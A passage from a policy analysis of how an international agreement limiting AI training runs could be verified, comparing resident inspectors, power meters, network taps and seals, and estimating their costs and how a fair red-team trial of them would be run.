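More frequent visits would do little against a forbidden run that pauses for each one, since even weekly visits would make the run take less than twice as long. Inspectors could also stay permanently. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that the thirty American gate inspectors at Votkinsk lived beside the missile factory for thirteen years. The method suited missiles because they are large and have to leave through a gate. A training run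 stays inside the machines, so an inspector walking down the aisle would learn no more about it than from camera footage.

Residents would be most useful for protecting the other instruments and responding quickly to alarms. They could watch every repair, check the seals on the meters daily and switch on the test heater at unpredictable times. After an alarm, they could skip the two days of travel and reach the suspicious racks in minutes, perhaps before the operator had switched the racks to permitted work.

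Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock in one hall takes about ten people, allowing for leave, so 100 halls would need 1,000. That is roughly ten times as many inspectors as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count. They put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Ten salaries would cost about $1 million a year, or 0.2% of what the hall cost to build. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the resident inspectors' tasks don't require such engineers, though. Inspectors can be trained to check seals and watch repairs, and a few specialists could support many halls remotely.

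The operator's main objection would be the risk to its secrets. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine code and confirm that it keeps only the information it needs. Cankaya suggests that operators could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. This makes it harder for one intelligence service to control a whole team, but the inspectors would still remember any secrets they saw.

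Residents could give much firmer assurance about machines that are supposed to be idle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require operators to switch off AI hardware whenever the available methods can't show that its use is permitted. Inspectors or other approved means would continually verify that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. The rack meters would make a shutdown easy to check, but the operator would lose all legitimate use of the hall.

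### Which should come first

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University, want continuous monitoring as the main layer and inspections as a backup. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Inspectors working for an institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to check another. This comparison shows what governments agreed to, which may differ from what worked. The analysis also grew out of a two-day research event. They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. In their reading of the record, states tend not to request an inspection of a suspected violator that has a great power behind it.

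Much of the monitoring they propose is coarse and would rely on data from power grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and readings that companies volunteer. Cankaya expects such aggregate measures to be too weak to expose secret AI development and wants evidence that identifies every computation a model performs. Cankaya also won't rely on seals alone, and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

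The two proposals disagree partly because they are meant to verify different rules. Cankaya wants to verify which models an operator runs and whether anyone uses them for banned purposes, and a power meter can't show either. The example agreement limits only the size of training runs. Coarse measurements are more useful for checking that limit, at least in a hall where the operator has declared no training. Neither proposal depends on frequent routine visits. Cankaya would eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, because it threatens confidentiality and is too slow for millions of computing jobs a day.

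Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they conclude that each method could eventually verify compliance by itself. They think operators could probably get around the three technical methods for now, while the three that depend on people need relatively little preparation.

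Combining sensors with reports from staff helps most where the sensors share a weakness. If a disguise defeats both the power meter and the tap, an engineer who knows of the run can still report it. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such a report. It depends on how many people the operator has to involve and how loyal they are, and a government can do a lot to frighten them.

For a 29-day run, monitoring has to take priority over inspections because a monthly inspection can arrive after the run has finished. But inspectors still have to visit to test the sensors and check their housings. If an agreement allowed visits only in response to alarms, its parties would slowly lose their reason to trust the readings.

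### What a fair trial would measure

Researchers have mostly tested these instruments one at a time, and often against disguises they designed themselves. A fair trial would put the whole set into working data halls and pay a separate team to defeat it. The attackers should have copies of every instrument to practice on because, as Cankaya notes, a real operator can rehearse on a replica in secret and use only the attacks that work reliably. The analysts shouldn't know whether or when a run takes place.

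The main result would be the share of runs that the analysts detect within 14 days, along with how much of each run the attackers had completed. The trial should also record how much hiding slowed the attackers down, how many false alarms permitted work caused, and what the analysts learned about the operator's models and customers. Some of the attacks should look like breakdowns and be mixed with real faults, to measure how often the analysts can tell sabotage from real faults.

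To show with 95% confidence that the instruments detect at least 90% of runs, the attackers would have to try 29 times and fail every time. They would also have to vary their method, because repeating the same one 29 times would prove little. False alarms take even longer to measure. Showing that a hall has fewer than one false alarm a year requires three years of permitted work without one, or three months at each of 12 halls.

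If each attempt used 790 accelerators, the lost revenue would be about $300,000 a day, based on Cankaya's estimate of what accelerators earn. All 29 attempts would cost $9 million if the analysts caught each one within a day, or $125 million if each lasted the full 14 days. The organizers would presumably give up on the instruments long before that.

### Readiness and overall cost

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind, or any pilot that combines these instruments in a working data center. The existing tests are much smaller, including Amodo Design's memory-wipe tests and one-rack pilot. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server traffic meter took a reading only every 15 seconds, and they acknowledge that the prototype is unrealistic in various ways. Lawfare describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a way for several parties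 to inspect the same code. That demonstration is relevant to the software in the sealed cabinet, but not to the sensors.

| Instrument | What exists | What the hall still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Routine use in nuclear safeguards | Cabinets that close properly, and review software that recognizes servers |
| Power meters | Routine use in electricity billing | Sealed housings and signed readings |
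| Detector for training in power readings | A simulation of a data center and experiments on real chips | Tests with an external meter on a large cluster |
| Byte meters between groups | Software on two servers | A sealed counter on each cable |
| Taps with hashes and reruns | Prototypes | A demonstration with real customers' traffic |

Ansari says power monitoring can be deployed today for coarse detection but needs more engineering before it can recognize AI work. Meters built into the chips would count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Instruments that inspectors can add to existing halls are therefore the only realistic choice for an agreement that starts soon.

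In a research note on network taps, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration in an inference-only setting. This is sensible because taps and power meters work best there, but success wouldn't show how well they work when training is permitted. The demonstration needn't be expensive, since Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for their device to cost little compared with the engineers' time.

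Equipping the example hall would cost far more than a demonstration but little compared with the hall itself. The rack meters would cost about $1.3 million, the taps $2–3 million, and the isolated room for reruns about $4.5 million if its three racks cost the same as the hall's. The total is around $8 million, or 1.7% of the hall's $470 million cost. Ten resident inspectors for five years would bring it to nearly 3%. Both figures are within Cankaya's target of under 10% but above the ideal of under 1%. The estimate leaves out seals, cameras, installation, closed cabinets and the computing time that the operator loses to repairs and wipes. Nobody will know how large those costs are until someone equips a hall.
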